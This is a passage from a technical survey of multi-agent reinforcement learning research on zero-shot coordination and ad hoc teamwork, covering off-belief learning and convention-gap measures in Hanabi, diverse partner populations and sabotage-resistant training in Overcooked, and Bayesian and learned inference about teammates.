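After three more levels, OBL's self-play score matched that of other-play, and its cross-play score was almost as high. The human proxy also did about twice as well with level-4 OBL agents as with other-play agents. But it scored higher still, 21.01, with a copy of itself, so the OBL agents still lacked many of its conventions.

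After level 2, OBL's scores with the rank-hinting partner fell slightly, while its scores with the colour-hinting partner kept rising. OBL's conventions are therefore consistent between runs, but other conventions are also sensible. The entropy method later achieved higher cross-play scores than OBL without a belief network or a hierarchy of levels.

### Training all the levels together

OBL needs a simulator that can restart the game from an imagined hand. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2021) avoided this requirement by returning to ordinary level-k reasoning, in which each level learns the best response to the level below. With five levels trained one after another, the top level averaged only 17.17 in cross-play.

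These agents had adapted too closely to their training partners. A level-5 agent scored 22.77 with the level-4 agent from its own run and 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. It lost all its lives in 0.4 per cent of games with the level-4 agent from its own run and 19.8 per cent of games with those from other runs.

Training all the levels together raised the cross-play score to 22.14. Each agent's partner changed during training, so the agent met a wider range of situations. Early in training the partner also acted almost randomly, which made its actions less informative and encouraged the agent to rely on grounded information. Cui and colleagues raised the score to 23.29 by training one more agent as the best response to the whole hierarchy, with the most weight on the top two levels. A cognitive hierarchy, in which each level trained with a mixture of all lower levels, reached 21.42,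 probably because most of its training partners came from weak levels.

In *Off-Team Learning*, Cui, Hu and colleagues addressed a weakness in OBL, which trains its belief network on games between π₀ players but applies it to games between π₁ players. The difference is extreme at level 1, where random players score close to 0 and the agents using the network score about 20. The network may then produce hands that contradict the hints a player has received.

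Their solution also trains the network on situations that π₁ players reach, while still interpreting the past as if π₀ players had acted. They tested it in a harder version of Hanabi with two lives and no check for impossible hands. In level-1 training, ordinary OBL produced a valid hand at about 83 per cent of timesteps, compared with over 99.5 per cent for the new method. At that level, ordinary OBL scored 16.71 in cross-play and the new method scored 21.15.

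In the standard game, Cui and colleagues also had agents practise with partners from neighbouring levels. Ordinary OBL's cross-play score peaked at 24.10 at level 3 and fell to 23.99 by level 5, whereas the modified version's score rose to 24.30.

### Measuring conventions by the risks players take

A low cross-play score can reveal that agents rely on different conventions, but it does not identify them. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, proposed a more direct measure for Hanabi. Each time a player plays a card, a program calculates the probability that it will not fit, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the share of plays that actually fail:

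Convention gap = (1/N) Σ p̂ᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ

N is the number of plays, p̂ᵢ is the predicted probability that play i fails, and yᵢ is 1 if it fails and 0 otherwise.

Suppose hints have narrowed a card to red or blue and to ranks 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 can be played. Excluding the copies the player can see, the card could be any of eight, three of which are playable. The predicted probability of failure is therefore 5/8, or 62.5 per cent. If plays like this failed only 10 per cent of the time, their convention gap would be 52.5 percentage points.

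Fukushima and colleagues proved that the gap approaches zero over many games if three conditions hold: the shuffle is fair, the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content, and the player knows only what happened in the game. With a fair shuffle and no outside information, a lasting gap therefore shows that the partner's choices carried extra information, but it does not prove that the players share a convention. For example, a simple program that always played the card its partner had hinted reached a gap of 15.5 points with a partner that hinted playable cards.

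The OBL hierarchy provides a useful test because each level allows agents to infer more. The table compares its levels with people in 425 two-player games on the website hanab.live, whose community publishes and teaches a system of conventions:

| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Convention gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBL level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.57 |
| OBL level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.40 |
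| OBL level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.91 |
| OBL level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.88 |
| OBL level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.68 |
| People | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.16 |

Higher-level agents play cards that look riskier when hints are read literally, yet their plays fail less often than those of level-1 agents. Even level-1 agents' plays fail slightly less often than expected from a literal reading, probably because their partners tend to hint playable cards, although level-1 agents don't consider why a hint was given.

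A larger gap does not necessarily mean better play, since the people averaged about 18.5 points and the level-5 agents 24.16. The gap also depends on the partner. In games with three hand-written programs, people chose cards with similar predicted risks, between 38 and 41 per cent. They failed 34.4 per cent of the time with a program that gave informative hints without taking into account what the person should do next, but 14.4 per cent of the time with one that chose hints to prompt a particular action.

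### Indirect hints and substitute conventions

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, October 2026) broke the gap down by situation. About three quarters of the level-5 gap came from playing a card immediately after the partner had hinted its colour. On a literal reading of the hint, these plays should fail 41.1 per cent of the time, but only 0.8 per cent did. People did about as well relative to the literal prediction.

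People and OBL agents differed most on hints about one card that lead the partner to play another. Players on hanab.live learn one such convention, called a finesse, in which the second card comes from an agreed position in the hand. When people played a card just after a colour hint about a different one, their gap was 61.3 points, compared with 13.7 for level-5 agents. In 193 of these plays, no hint had pointed to the card played, and the predicted failure rate was 69.6 per cent while the actual rate was 5.7 per cent. People made plays after such indirect colour hints about nine times as often as level-5 agents did, and no OBL level had a gap close to theirs.

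Fukushima and Puphal suggest that OBL may be unable to learn such hints because it interprets every action as the choice of the policy one level below. A level-1 agent hints at a card to share facts about that card. If its hints give little information about which other card to play, level 2 has no basis for learning a finesse, and the same may be true of later levels. Players on hanab.live, by contrast, can learn the system before they meet. Even pairs with almost no recorded games together had a gap of 22.1 points.

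To find out how much the agents' conventions contributed to their scores, Fukushima and Puphal blocked level-5 agents from playing cards in particular situations and made them take their next-best action instead. When the agents couldn't play a card immediately after a colour hint about it, they scored 2.03 fewer points per game. Much of that loss may have come from delay, since the agents played many of the blocked cards a turn later.

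Fukushima and Puphal also sorted the agents' plays into 105 narrower situations. Blocking plays in the situation that contributed most to the gap lowered the score by 0.39 points, but blocking random plays equally often lowered it by 0.27. The agents could often get the same message across in another way.

Blocking the top eight of these narrower situations together lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the losses from blocking each one separately added up to only 0.77. A convention can therefore account for much of the gap and still be easy to replace, as long as its substitutes remain available. Retrained agents might find more substitutes, so these figures probably overstate the lasting loss.

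Pairing agents from different levels also lowered scores when one of them was purely grounded. A level-1 agent averaged 21.09 with a copy of itself but 19.33 with a level-5 partner. The level-5 agent inferred too much from its partner's hints, and 13.3 per cent of the cards it played immediately after a colour hint failed. Levels 2 to 5 were much more compatible, and every pairing of different levels among them averaged between 22.84 and 23.80.

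## Training with a diverse population of partners

The methods described so far try to make separately trained agents settle on compatible policies. They help less when an agent's partner uses a different policy. In Hanabi, for example, agents trained with off-belief learning coordinated well with one another but much less well with a human proxy. Other researchers assume that partners will differ and train an agent to work with many of them.

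Their usual recipe has two stages. The designer first generates a population of N partners, π₁ to π_N, that behave differently from one another. One ego agent then trains to do as well as possible with all of them on average:

J_pop(πₑ) = (1/N) Σ J(πₑ, πᵢ)

The partners stop learning before the second stage, so the ego agent has to adapt to them. It usually has a memory, which lets it work out during a game what kind of partner it has. The objective is the same as in ad hoc teamwork, except that generated partners replace the held-out ones. The method therefore relies on the agent's ability to cooperate with generated partners carrying over to real ones.

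### Fictitious co-play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, proposed a simple way to generate partners called fictitious co-play (FCP). They trained 32 agents by self-play with different seeds and saved three checkpoints of each: before training, at half its final score, and at the end of training. The different seeds produce a variety of conventions, such as which way two cooks turn to pass each other, and the checkpoints add a variety of skill levels without extra training.

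To find out which kind of variety mattered, Strouse and colleagues changed the population and tested the resulting ego agents in Overcooked. The table gives the average number of soups delivered in 540 timesteps:

| Training partners | With human proxy | With held-out self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds and checkpoints (FCP) | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Seeds only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
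| Seeds, checkpoints and network designs | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Seeds and network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

Without checkpoints, FCP's score with the human proxy fell by more than half. A beginner may stand in a doorway or ignore a finished soup, and an agent trained only with experts has not learned how to respond. Varying the partners' network designs helped only when there were no checkpoints. FCP also did better with people than the methods Strouse and colleagues compared it with.

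They doubted that the approach would scale to harder games, because the population might have to be unrealistically large. For instance, if partners had to agree on a code of ten signals for ten meanings, 32 seeds would cover fewer than one in 100,000 of the possible codes.

### Rewarding partners for being different

Different seeds can also produce nearly the same strategy, as the Rainbow runs in Hanabi did. Designers can avoid this by rewarding the population for variety. Maximum-entropy population training (MEP) does so with an entropy bonus, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*. If π̄ is the average of the partners' policies, an objective of this type is

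E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ) + α Ent(π̄(· | sₜ)) ) ]

The bonus is high when the population as a whole spreads its choices over many actions, but it does not distinguish partners that disagree from partners that each act at random. Suppose two agents can go left or right. If one always goes left and the other always goes right, the average policy is evenly split and its entropy is log 2, or about 0.69. The entropy is the same if both agents choose left or right at random with equal probability.

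The Jensen–Shannon divergence removes this ambiguity by subtracting the average entropy of the individual policies:

JSD(s) = Ent(π̄(· | s)) − (1/N) Σ Ent(πⱼ(· | s))

The divergence is 0.69 for the two agents that disagree and 0 for the two that toss coins. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) reports that Trajectory Diversity (TrajeDi) uses this kind of divergence to measure how much policies differ. TrajeDi compares whole courses of play, while the formula above compares choices in a single state.

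Both methods reward differences in behaviour, whether or not those differences matter to a partner. Two cooks who take different routes through an empty part of the kitchen count as diverse, although the same partner could work equally well with both.

Adversarial diversity instead counts two policies as different if they fail together. LIPO and BRDiv, two methods of this type, look for agents that do well with their own teammates and badly with the rest of the population. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, write the objective for m policies as

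Σᵢ [ J(πᵢ, πᵢ) − (λ/(m − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} J(πᵢ, πⱼ) ]

The first term is the self-play score, and λ sets the weight of the penalty for good cross-play. With λ = 0.25, two lever-game agents that always pull the same full-value lever score 2 × (1 − 0.25) = 1.5. If they pull different full-value levers, they score 2, so the objective pushes them towards different conventions.

### Partners that fail on purpose

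Agents can also lower their cross-play scores by deliberately failing with outsiders, which researchers call self-sabotage. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) describes how they do this with a handshake. An agent makes a particular opening move, cooperates if its partner responds as its own teammate would, and otherwise plays badly on purpose. Its self-play score stays high and its cross-play score drops to almost zero, which counts as diversity under the objective. An ego agent learns little from such a partner because nearly everything it tries fails.

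In Cramped Room, Lauffer and colleagues found that agents trained with adversarial diversity scored 240 in self-play but 1.25 in cross-play. When paired with outsiders, the agents stood in front of the plate dispenser so that nobody could finish a dish.

Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh's method CoMeDi (2023) tries to prevent sabotage with mixed play. Part of a training episode mixes self-play with cross-play, and the agent then continues in ordinary self-play from the resulting state. An agent that sabotages the first part therefore reduces its own reward in the second. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (2023) also makes self-play and cross-play hard for agents to tell apart during training.

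Lauffer and colleagues argue that hiding this difference is not enough, and give a game in which there is nothing to recognise. One player chooses a row and the other a column, and they share the reward:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The sensible pair of conventions is A with C and B with E. Each scores 1 in self-play, and players from different teams score 0 together, so the adversarial objective is 2. If the first team switches from C to D, its self-play score falls to 0.9, but its column player scores −1 with the other team's row player. With λ = 0.25, the objective rises to 1.9 + 0.25 = 2.15. D is worse than C whatever the other player does, so the only reason to choose it is to lower the score with outsiders.

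Their remedy, rational policy gradient, requires every policy in the population to be a best response to some possible partner. This rules out D but allows C and E. To enforce this, they give each agent a training partner called a manipulator. The agent is trained only to maximise its reward, mostly in games with its manipulator. The manipulator predicts how the agent will learn from these games and plays to steer it towards a policy that differs from the others.

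In Cramped Room, agents trained this way scored 240 in both self-play and cross-play, while CoMeDi agents scored 220 in self-play and 2 in cross-play. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that the kitchen has very little genuine diversity. However, their method also found a rational partner with which an ordinary self-play agent scored only 4.6, because the agent expected both cooks to circulate clockwise and the partner went the other way. So the kitchen does allow incompatible habits, although an agent can learn to accommodate them.

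The method takes about three times as long as ordinary adversarial diversity and does not guarantee that the agents' policies are truly rational. The poor result for CoMeDi also comes from the developers of a competing method. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* provides separate evidence that CoMeDi does not eliminate sabotage. In its test, agents could ruin a simple game by leaving the playing area, and sabotage was measured by how often they did so when paired with outsiders. The paper's own method, which trains agents on simulated continuations of both self-play and cross-play, produced less sabotage than either LIPO or CoMeDi.

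### Choosing partners the agent handles badly

An ego agent can have a high average score over the population and still fail with some partners. One that scores 200 with nine partners and 0 with the tenth averages 180, so it ranks higher under the standard objective than one that scores 170 with all ten. Li and colleagues call the failure with the tenth partner cooperative incompatibility. Their method, COLE, repeatedly trains a new policy with a mixture of the existing ones, giving more weight to those that cooperate badly with the rest. In a trial with 130 people, participants preferred COLE's agents to those trained with the baseline methods.

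Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, generate new partners to expose the ego agent's weaknesses. They measure a weakness by cooperative regret, the difference between the best score anyone could get with a partner and the score the ego agent gets:

CR(πₑ, π₋ₑ) = J(BR(π₋ₑ), π₋ₑ) − J(πₑ, π₋ₑ)

The ego agent's regret with a partner is how much worse it scores than BR(π₋ₑ), a best response to that partner. A partner that no agent can do well with therefore causes little regret. Training alternates between finding partners that cause high regret and teaching the ego agent to reduce it, while keeping earlier partners in the population.

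Regret can't always reach zero. Suppose two agents each fetch one of two objects at the same moment and succeed only if they choose different ones. If one possible partner always fetches the first object and another always fetches the second, no ego agent can be sure of succeeding with both.

Maximising regret also encourages sabotage, since a partner can raise it by doing badly with the ego agent. Wang and colleagues first add a reward for competence, λJ(BR(π₋ₑ), π₋ₑ). They prove that the best score anyone can get with the resulting partner is then at least

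(λR_max + R_min)/(λ + 1)

R_max is the most any team can earn, and R_min is the least the ego agent can earn with any partner. If R_max is 200 and R_min is 0, setting λ to 1 guarantees a partner with which some agent could earn at least 100, and setting λ to 3 raises the guarantee to 150.

This guarantee covers only games played from the start. A partner could still play competently with its best response but become useless in situations that arise only with the ego agent. ROTATE therefore applies the objective, including the reward for competence, from every state that agents visit during training. Wang and colleagues report that the resulting ego agents did significantly better with unseen partners than agents trained with earlier methods, both in Overcooked and in a foraging game.

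### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, dispensed with the population. They trained an agent with a copy of itself, but in a different environment each time:

J_CEC(π) = E_m[ J_m(π, π) ]

Here m is a randomly chosen environment and J_m is the return in it. For Overcooked, a program takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens and places the pots, ingredients, plates and delivery points at random, but so that the cooks can still complete the task. The program can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens.

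A simple game illustrates why training across varied environments might help with unfamiliar partners. Two agents, red and blue, start on opposite sides of a grid and earn a reward when they occupy different green squares. If the squares never move, one self-play run can settle on red going up and blue going down, while another settles on the opposite. When the starting positions and squares change every time, memorising a route doesn't work, and agents do better by watching where the other is going. Agents trained with Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC) scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on a layout they had never seen, close to the 0.955 that a perfect partner could achieve.

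In Overcooked, CEC agents outperformed the competing agents in cross-play on the five standard kitchens, even though Jha and colleagues had trained only the competing agents on those kitchens. On 100 new kitchens, FCP scored 0, as did E3T, a self-play method that makes the partner act partly at random. In a trial with 80 people, E3T earned more points than CEC, but participants rated CEC higher and collided with it less often.

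Varied environments do not remove every convention, because a rule like "always choose the left-hand goal" works wherever the goals are. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested CEC in a foraging game with two goals, where both agents must wait at the same one. CEC agents handled new goal positions well but did worse with new partners.

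Zhang and colleagues therefore combined variety in partners with variety in environments. They trained six agents, kept checkpoints of each, and trained an ego agent with all of them, using many environments at both stages. With new partners and new goal positions, their method scored about twice as much as CEC. In tests with 73 people in two Overcooked kitchens, it also scored higher than five other methods, including FCP, CoMeDi and CEC.

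Jha and colleagues had tried a similar combination, adding E3T's random partners to CEC, but the average cross-play score on the standard kitchens fell from 130.51 to 28.21. They suspected that the extra noise required larger networks and longer training. Zhang and colleagues used trained partners rather than random moves and also had the ego agent predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what its partner does. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered cross-play scores.

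### Blocking states

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, create different partners by making some situations costly. In its simplest form, their method changes a partner's reward to

R̃ = R − α if the next state is blocked, and R̃ = R otherwise

A cook that is penalized for using its usual corridor learns to take the other route and still deliver soup. In practice, the penalty increases gradually as agents approach the blocked state. The program also learns not to block states that the task requires, such as picking up a plate.

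One policy learns to play while avoiding whichever state is blocked, so it can act as many different partners. The ego agent trains half the time with this policy and half with a copy of itself. It receives the ordinary reward but no information about which state its partner is avoiding.

Kang and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked and in Multi-Destination Spread, where four agents must reach four different goals and can divide them up in 24 ways. The table gives cross-play scores:

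| Training method | Multi-Destination Spread | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play (IPPO) | 77.4 | 32 | 41 | 187 | 10 |
| FCP | 236.3 | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 |
| MEP | 127.6 | 83 | 143 | 205 | 43 |
| CEC | not tested | 52 | 175 | 219 | 81 |
| State blocking | 957.2 | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 |

In Multi-Destination Spread, every method in the table scored at least 960 in self-play, so the other methods failed with unfamiliar partners almost entirely because those partners divided up the goals differently. State blocking also did best in tests with 40 people in all five standard kitchens. Kang and colleagues tuned state blocking separately for each environment but used the published settings for the other methods, which may account for some of its lead.

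### Does variety in training carry over to new partners?

A generated population contains only the behaviour that its objective rewards. In the ten-lever game, for example, ten agents score 9.9 on the adversarial objective with λ = 0.25 if they cover all ten levers, but about 9.94 if two share a full-value lever and nobody pulls the odd one. The best population therefore leaves out the odd lever, which every other-play agent chooses, so an ego agent trained with that population has no reason to pull it.

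*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) reports a similar result in Overcooked. A CoMeDi population learned no strategies involving tomatoes, and an ego agent trained with it did poorly with people. Using a generative model trained on the population's games to produce further partners improved the results somewhat, but the model did not discover any tomato strategies either.

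Training with more varied partners doesn't reliably improve coordination. Zhang and colleagues measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence of several partner populations in the standard kitchens. CoMeDi's population was the most varied, at 0.429 compared with 0.299 for their own, yet their ego agent scored higher. The training also differed in other ways, which may have affected the scores. Average divergence can also hide near-duplicates. In Forced Coordination, for example, the two most similar MEP partners had a divergence of only 0.005.

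Kang and colleagues varied one factor at a time, which gives clearer evidence. In Counter Circuit, blocking one state at a time worked best, probably because blocking more left the partners with too few sensible options. In Coordination Ring, where self-play agents have more good ways to coordinate, blocking two worked best. The ego agent also still needed partners that play well without any blocking. When it no longer trained with copies of itself, its cross-play score in Counter Circuit fell from 168 to 68.6.

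The ranking of the methods also varies between studies. Jha and colleagues found that CEC did better than FCP in cross-play, while Kang and colleagues found that FCP scored higher in three of the four kitchens. In the controlled comparison in *JaxAHT*, no method was best at every task. ROTATE, CoMeDi and FCP, which is the simplest of the methods, were among the strongest overall.

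## Ad hoc teamwork and inference about teammates

An ego agent that has trained with many partners still has to work out which kind it is facing. Researchers in ad hoc teamwork have studied this problem since 2010, when Stone and colleagues described a good ad hoc teammate as having a toolbox. Each tool suits one class of teammates, and the agent also needs a way to tell which class it has met.

### Pick-up games and teaching a teammate

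Stone and colleagues modelled ad hoc teamwork on pick-up soccer. A good player who joins a game among strangers watches the others, then takes the centre of the field if they are weaker and a supporting role if they are better. The researchers wanted robots at RoboCup, an annual robot soccer competition, to adapt in the same way. For example, a robot should detect that its team has no goalkeeper and take that position.

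An agent can also influence what its teammates learn. Stone and Kraus analysed a problem in which a teacher and a learner take turns choosing one of three options with uncertain payoffs. Only the teacher knows each option's average payoff, and only the teacher can choose the best option. The learner tries any available option whose payoff it has not yet seen, then always chooses the one with the highest average so far. The teacher cannot reprogram the learner or talk to it, but both see every result.

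Suppose option A, which only the teacher can use, always gives 2 points. Option B gives 1 point nine times in ten and otherwise nothing, and option C always gives 0.2. The learner has seen B once, when it gave nothing, and C once, so it now prefers C. If each player has one turn left, the teacher should take A, for an expected joint total of 2.2 points, compared with 1.73 if the teacher demonstrates B. With two turns each, the expected total is 4.56 if the teacher demonstrates B and then takes A, and 4.4 if the teacher takes A twice. By demonstrating B, the teacher gives up 1.1 points on average, but the learner will then probably choose B on both of its turns.

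Stone and Kraus proved which options a teacher should consider and gave an efficient algorithm for finding the best one when payoffs take discrete values. *Teaching and leading an ad hoc teammate* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2013) also covered teams whose members act at the same time.

### Teammate types

The teacher in that problem knows exactly how the learner behaves. An agent without this knowledge can start with a library of types, each of which is a complete policy that a teammate might follow. Stefano Albrecht and Subramanian Ramamoorthy put this idea into game-theoretic form in 2013, drawing on Harsanyi's earlier work on games in which players have hidden types. The agent gives each type θ a probability and applies Bayes' rule whenever the teammate acts:

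P(θ | a, τ) = P(a | θ, τ) P(θ | τ) / Σ_θ′ P(a | θ′, τ) P(θ′ | τ)

Here τ is the history so far and a is the teammate's latest action. The agent then chooses the action with the highest expected return, averaged over the types according to their probabilities.

For example, suppose a teammate is equally likely to be one of two types. The first goes left with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. If the teammate goes left twice, the probability of the first type is

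0.5 × 0.8² / (0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2²) = 0.32/0.34 ≈ 0.94

The teammate will move left next with probability 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2, or about 0.76, so an agent that has to go the same way should go left.

### When the true type is missing

The update can only redistribute probability among the types in the library. Suppose the teammate goes left half the time, which neither type does. Each move to the left multiplies the odds in favour of the first type by 4, and each move to the right divides them by 4. After 100 moves, one direction could easily be ahead by ten. The odds would then be 4¹⁰, or more than a million to one, in favour of a type that predicts the teammate badly. More evidence doesn't correct the mistake, because the agent gives no probability to both types being wrong.

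If a type gives some action a probability of zero, seeing the teammate take that action once rules the type out for good, even if it predicted everything else correctly.

Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, in *Making Friends on the Fly*, used a gentler rule in their method, PLASTIC. It multiplies each type's weight by

1 − η(1 − P(a | θ, τ))

and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The designer sets η to at most 0.5, so a single surprise can at worst halve a type's weight before rescaling. With η = 0.5, two moves to the left raise the first type in the example to only 0.69. A lead of ten moves gives odds of about 58 to one instead of a million. The price is slower learning when the true type is in the library.

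### Pursuit and robot soccer

PLASTIC builds its library from records of earlier teammates. One version trains a decision tree to predict what each teammate would do. It then plans by simulating many possible futures, sampling one teammate type from its current beliefs for each simulation. Soccer is too complex to simulate well in this way, so a second version learns a policy for playing with each earlier team and uses its beliefs to choose among these policies.

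Barrett and colleagues tested the first version in the pursuit game, where four predators must surround a randomly moving prey on a grid whose edges wrap round. *Empirical Evaluation of Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Pursuit Domain* (Barrett, Stone and Kraus, 2011) had already used the game to study unfamiliar teammates. In the PLASTIC study, students had written most of the teammate programs for two courses in which nobody had mentioned ad hoc teams. The soccer agent joined attackers from seven existing teams, including six from the 2013 RoboCup competition, and tried to score against up to five defenders.

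PLASTIC adapted quickly to new teammates in both games. Barrett and colleagues also measured how well PLASTIC's library predicted teammates' actions, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than treating all actions as equally likely. For the 29 student programs from the second course, a library of hand-written types scored 0.098 and a library learned from the students' programs scored 0.301. The learned library's score fell only to 0.280 when they left out the type learned from the program being predicted.

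The true type was not essential in the pursuit game, because other students had written similar programs. This depends on the teammates having something in common. The teammates also did not learn during the game, so an agent's beliefs about them could not go out of date.

### Grouping partners into types

Designers can also form types automatically from a population of trained partners. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* that an ego agent trained with a whole population often settles on one compromise policy instead of adapting.

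Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a game of 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. Bob then guesses the number or passes. He gains 1 point for a correct guess, loses 1 for a wrong guess and gets 0 for passing, and then learns the number. If Alice sticks to a code with a different signal for each number, Bob can pass the first time he sees each of three signals, guess correctly when any of them comes up again, and work out the fourth by elimination. This would earn him about 13 points whatever the code. Yet a single ego agent playing Bob had more difficulty as the researchers added more Alices to its training population.

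Their method, TBS, trains several specialists instead. It first measures how similar two pairs of agents are by comparing their cross-play with their self-play:

s(A, B) = [ J(A¹, B²) + J(B¹, A²) ] / [ J(A¹, A²) + J(B¹, B²) ]

If both pairs score 200 on their own and 50 when mixed, their similarity is 100/400 = 0.25. The program groups similar pairs into clusters and trains a best response to each cluster.

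To choose a specialist during a game, TBS uses networks that predict the partner's next goal, such as fetching an onion. Each cluster has its own network, and a general network has learned from all the clusters. The agent picks the cluster whose predictions have been closest to the general network's. Unlike a Bayesian update, this does not directly check the predictions against what the partner did.

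When paired with ten held-out partners in Overcooked, TBS matched or beat a single best response in six of seven kitchens under full observability and in all seven under partial observability. Its advantage in the Counter Circuit kitchen grew with the size of the training population. But the held-out partners came from the same kind of training as that population, so most probably resembled one of the clusters.

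### What a partner is able to do

A type describes how a teammate behaves in one task, so it may be useless in the next. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) instead infer what a partner can do, such as lift a plate or enter a room. After each task, their program draws many combinations of abilities at random and plans how a team with each combination would have done the task. It keeps the combinations whose plans resemble what happened and uses them to divide the work in the next task.

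In a simulated household with 20 possible abilities, the estimates of a partner's abilities were almost entirely correct after five tasks. In Overcooked, about a fifth of the estimates for the ten abilities were still wrong. Overcooked allows many equally good divisions of labour, so a cook who never chops may be unable to chop or may have left it to the other cook. Comparing the partner's behaviour with several good plans instead of one substantially improved the estimates in recordings of 15 people.

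### Teams that change size

Most of these methods assume a fixed team. In open ad hoc teamwork, teammates can arrive or leave during the task, which is hard to handle with a neural network that takes a fixed number of inputs. Planning is also harder, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the size of the team.

Rahman, Höpner, Christianos and Albrecht addressed both problems in 2021 with graph-based policy learning. Their agent represents the team as a graph with one node per member, so a newcomer simply adds a node. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, summarises each teammate's behaviour, and a second network predicts everyone's next action. The agent estimates the value of a joint action from individual and pairwise terms:

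Q(a) = Σⱼ Qⱼ(aⱼ) + Σ_{j<k} Qⱼₖ(aⱼ, aₖ)

Five agents that each have six actions have 7,776 joint actions, but this formula needs only 390 numbers, 30 for the individual agents and 360 for the ten pairs. To choose its own action, the agent averages Q over its teammates' predicted actions.

A designer may also control more than one member of the team. For example, a company might send three robots to a site where other companies' robots are already working. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024), by Caroline Wang, Arrasy Rahman and colleagues, defines a setting in which the designer controls any number of the agents and that number can vary. This setting includes both ordinary ad hoc teamwork, where the designer controls one agent, and ordinary cooperative training, where the designer controls all of them. Their method gives the controlled agents a learned summary of how the others behave. It scored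 higher than the baselines in a predator–prey game and in StarCraft battles.

### Learning to summarise a partner

The per-teammate summaries in graph-based policy learning remove the need for a list of types. LIAM, which Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht introduced in 2021, trains such a summary directly. A recurrent encoder turns the ego agent's own observations and actions into a list of numbers, the partner vector z. During training, a decoder has to reconstruct what the teammates are observing and doing from z alone. In essence, training minimises

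−Σₜ [ log p(oₜ⁻ | zₜ) + log p(aₜ⁻ | zₜ) ]

where o⁻ and a⁻ are the teammates' observations and actions. The ego agent's policy receives z as an extra input. Designers discard the decoder after training, so the agent never needs access to its teammates' observations when it meets new ones.

MeLIBA, which Zintgraf and colleagues introduced in the same year, uses meta-learning to train an agent to adapt to its partners. The agent meets many partners during training and maintains a probability distribution over partner vectors, which serves the same purpose as the beliefs about types. Because the training objective covers the whole encounter, the agent can learn to use early steps to find out about a partner if this helps later. MeLIBA also separates a partner's lasting strategy from its current behavior.

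These additions do not always help. In *JaxAHT*'s controlled comparison, they improved scores mainly in Overcooked and lowered them in a small version of Hanabi. One possible reason is that ordinary recurrent agents already learn enough about their partners.

*Partner modelling emerges in recurrent agents (but only when it matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) describes simple recurrent agents trained with varied partners in Overcooked, without a decoder or any reward for predicting partners. The agents' memories nevertheless came to contain structured information about how good their partners were at different tasks, and the agents adapted quickly to new partners. This happened when an agent could influence its partner's behaviour by controlling who did which task. Without that influence, knowing the partner's abilities is much less useful.

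### Deciding whether to cooperate

The value of modelling a partner also depends on what the agent can already see. In *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026) studied agents whose goals may differ from their teammates'. In one of their games, two agents each earn 1 if they meet at a corner that both value, while an agent that goes to the centre alone earns 0.2, so heading for a corner is worthwhile only if the chance of meeting the teammate there is above 20 per cent. Each agent also displays a noisy cue about its goals.

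Their method, GRILL, first learns how to pursue goals by imitating other agents, then learns from rewards which goal to pursue. It earned more reward overall than LIAM and the other baselines. In a foraging game where the agents wanted different fruits, it chose achievable and rewarding goals more than 90 per cent of the time, though it missed some good opportunities to cooperate. In the corner game, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent whose teammate shared none of its goals went to the centre less than 30 per cent of the time.

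Taylor-Davies and colleagues then added a component like LIAM's that predicts the teammate's actions. It helped most when the agent had to infer the teammate's goals from behaviour. In the foraging game, it raised returns by 5.5 per cent when the cue about those goals was clear, 95.2 per cent when the cue was very noisy, and 142.6 per cent when there was no cue.

### Partners out of view

Sometimes an agent cannot see what its partner is doing. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, studied this problem with cooks that see only a 7 × 7 window around themselves. Their method, PIP, estimates where an unseen partner is and what it will do next.

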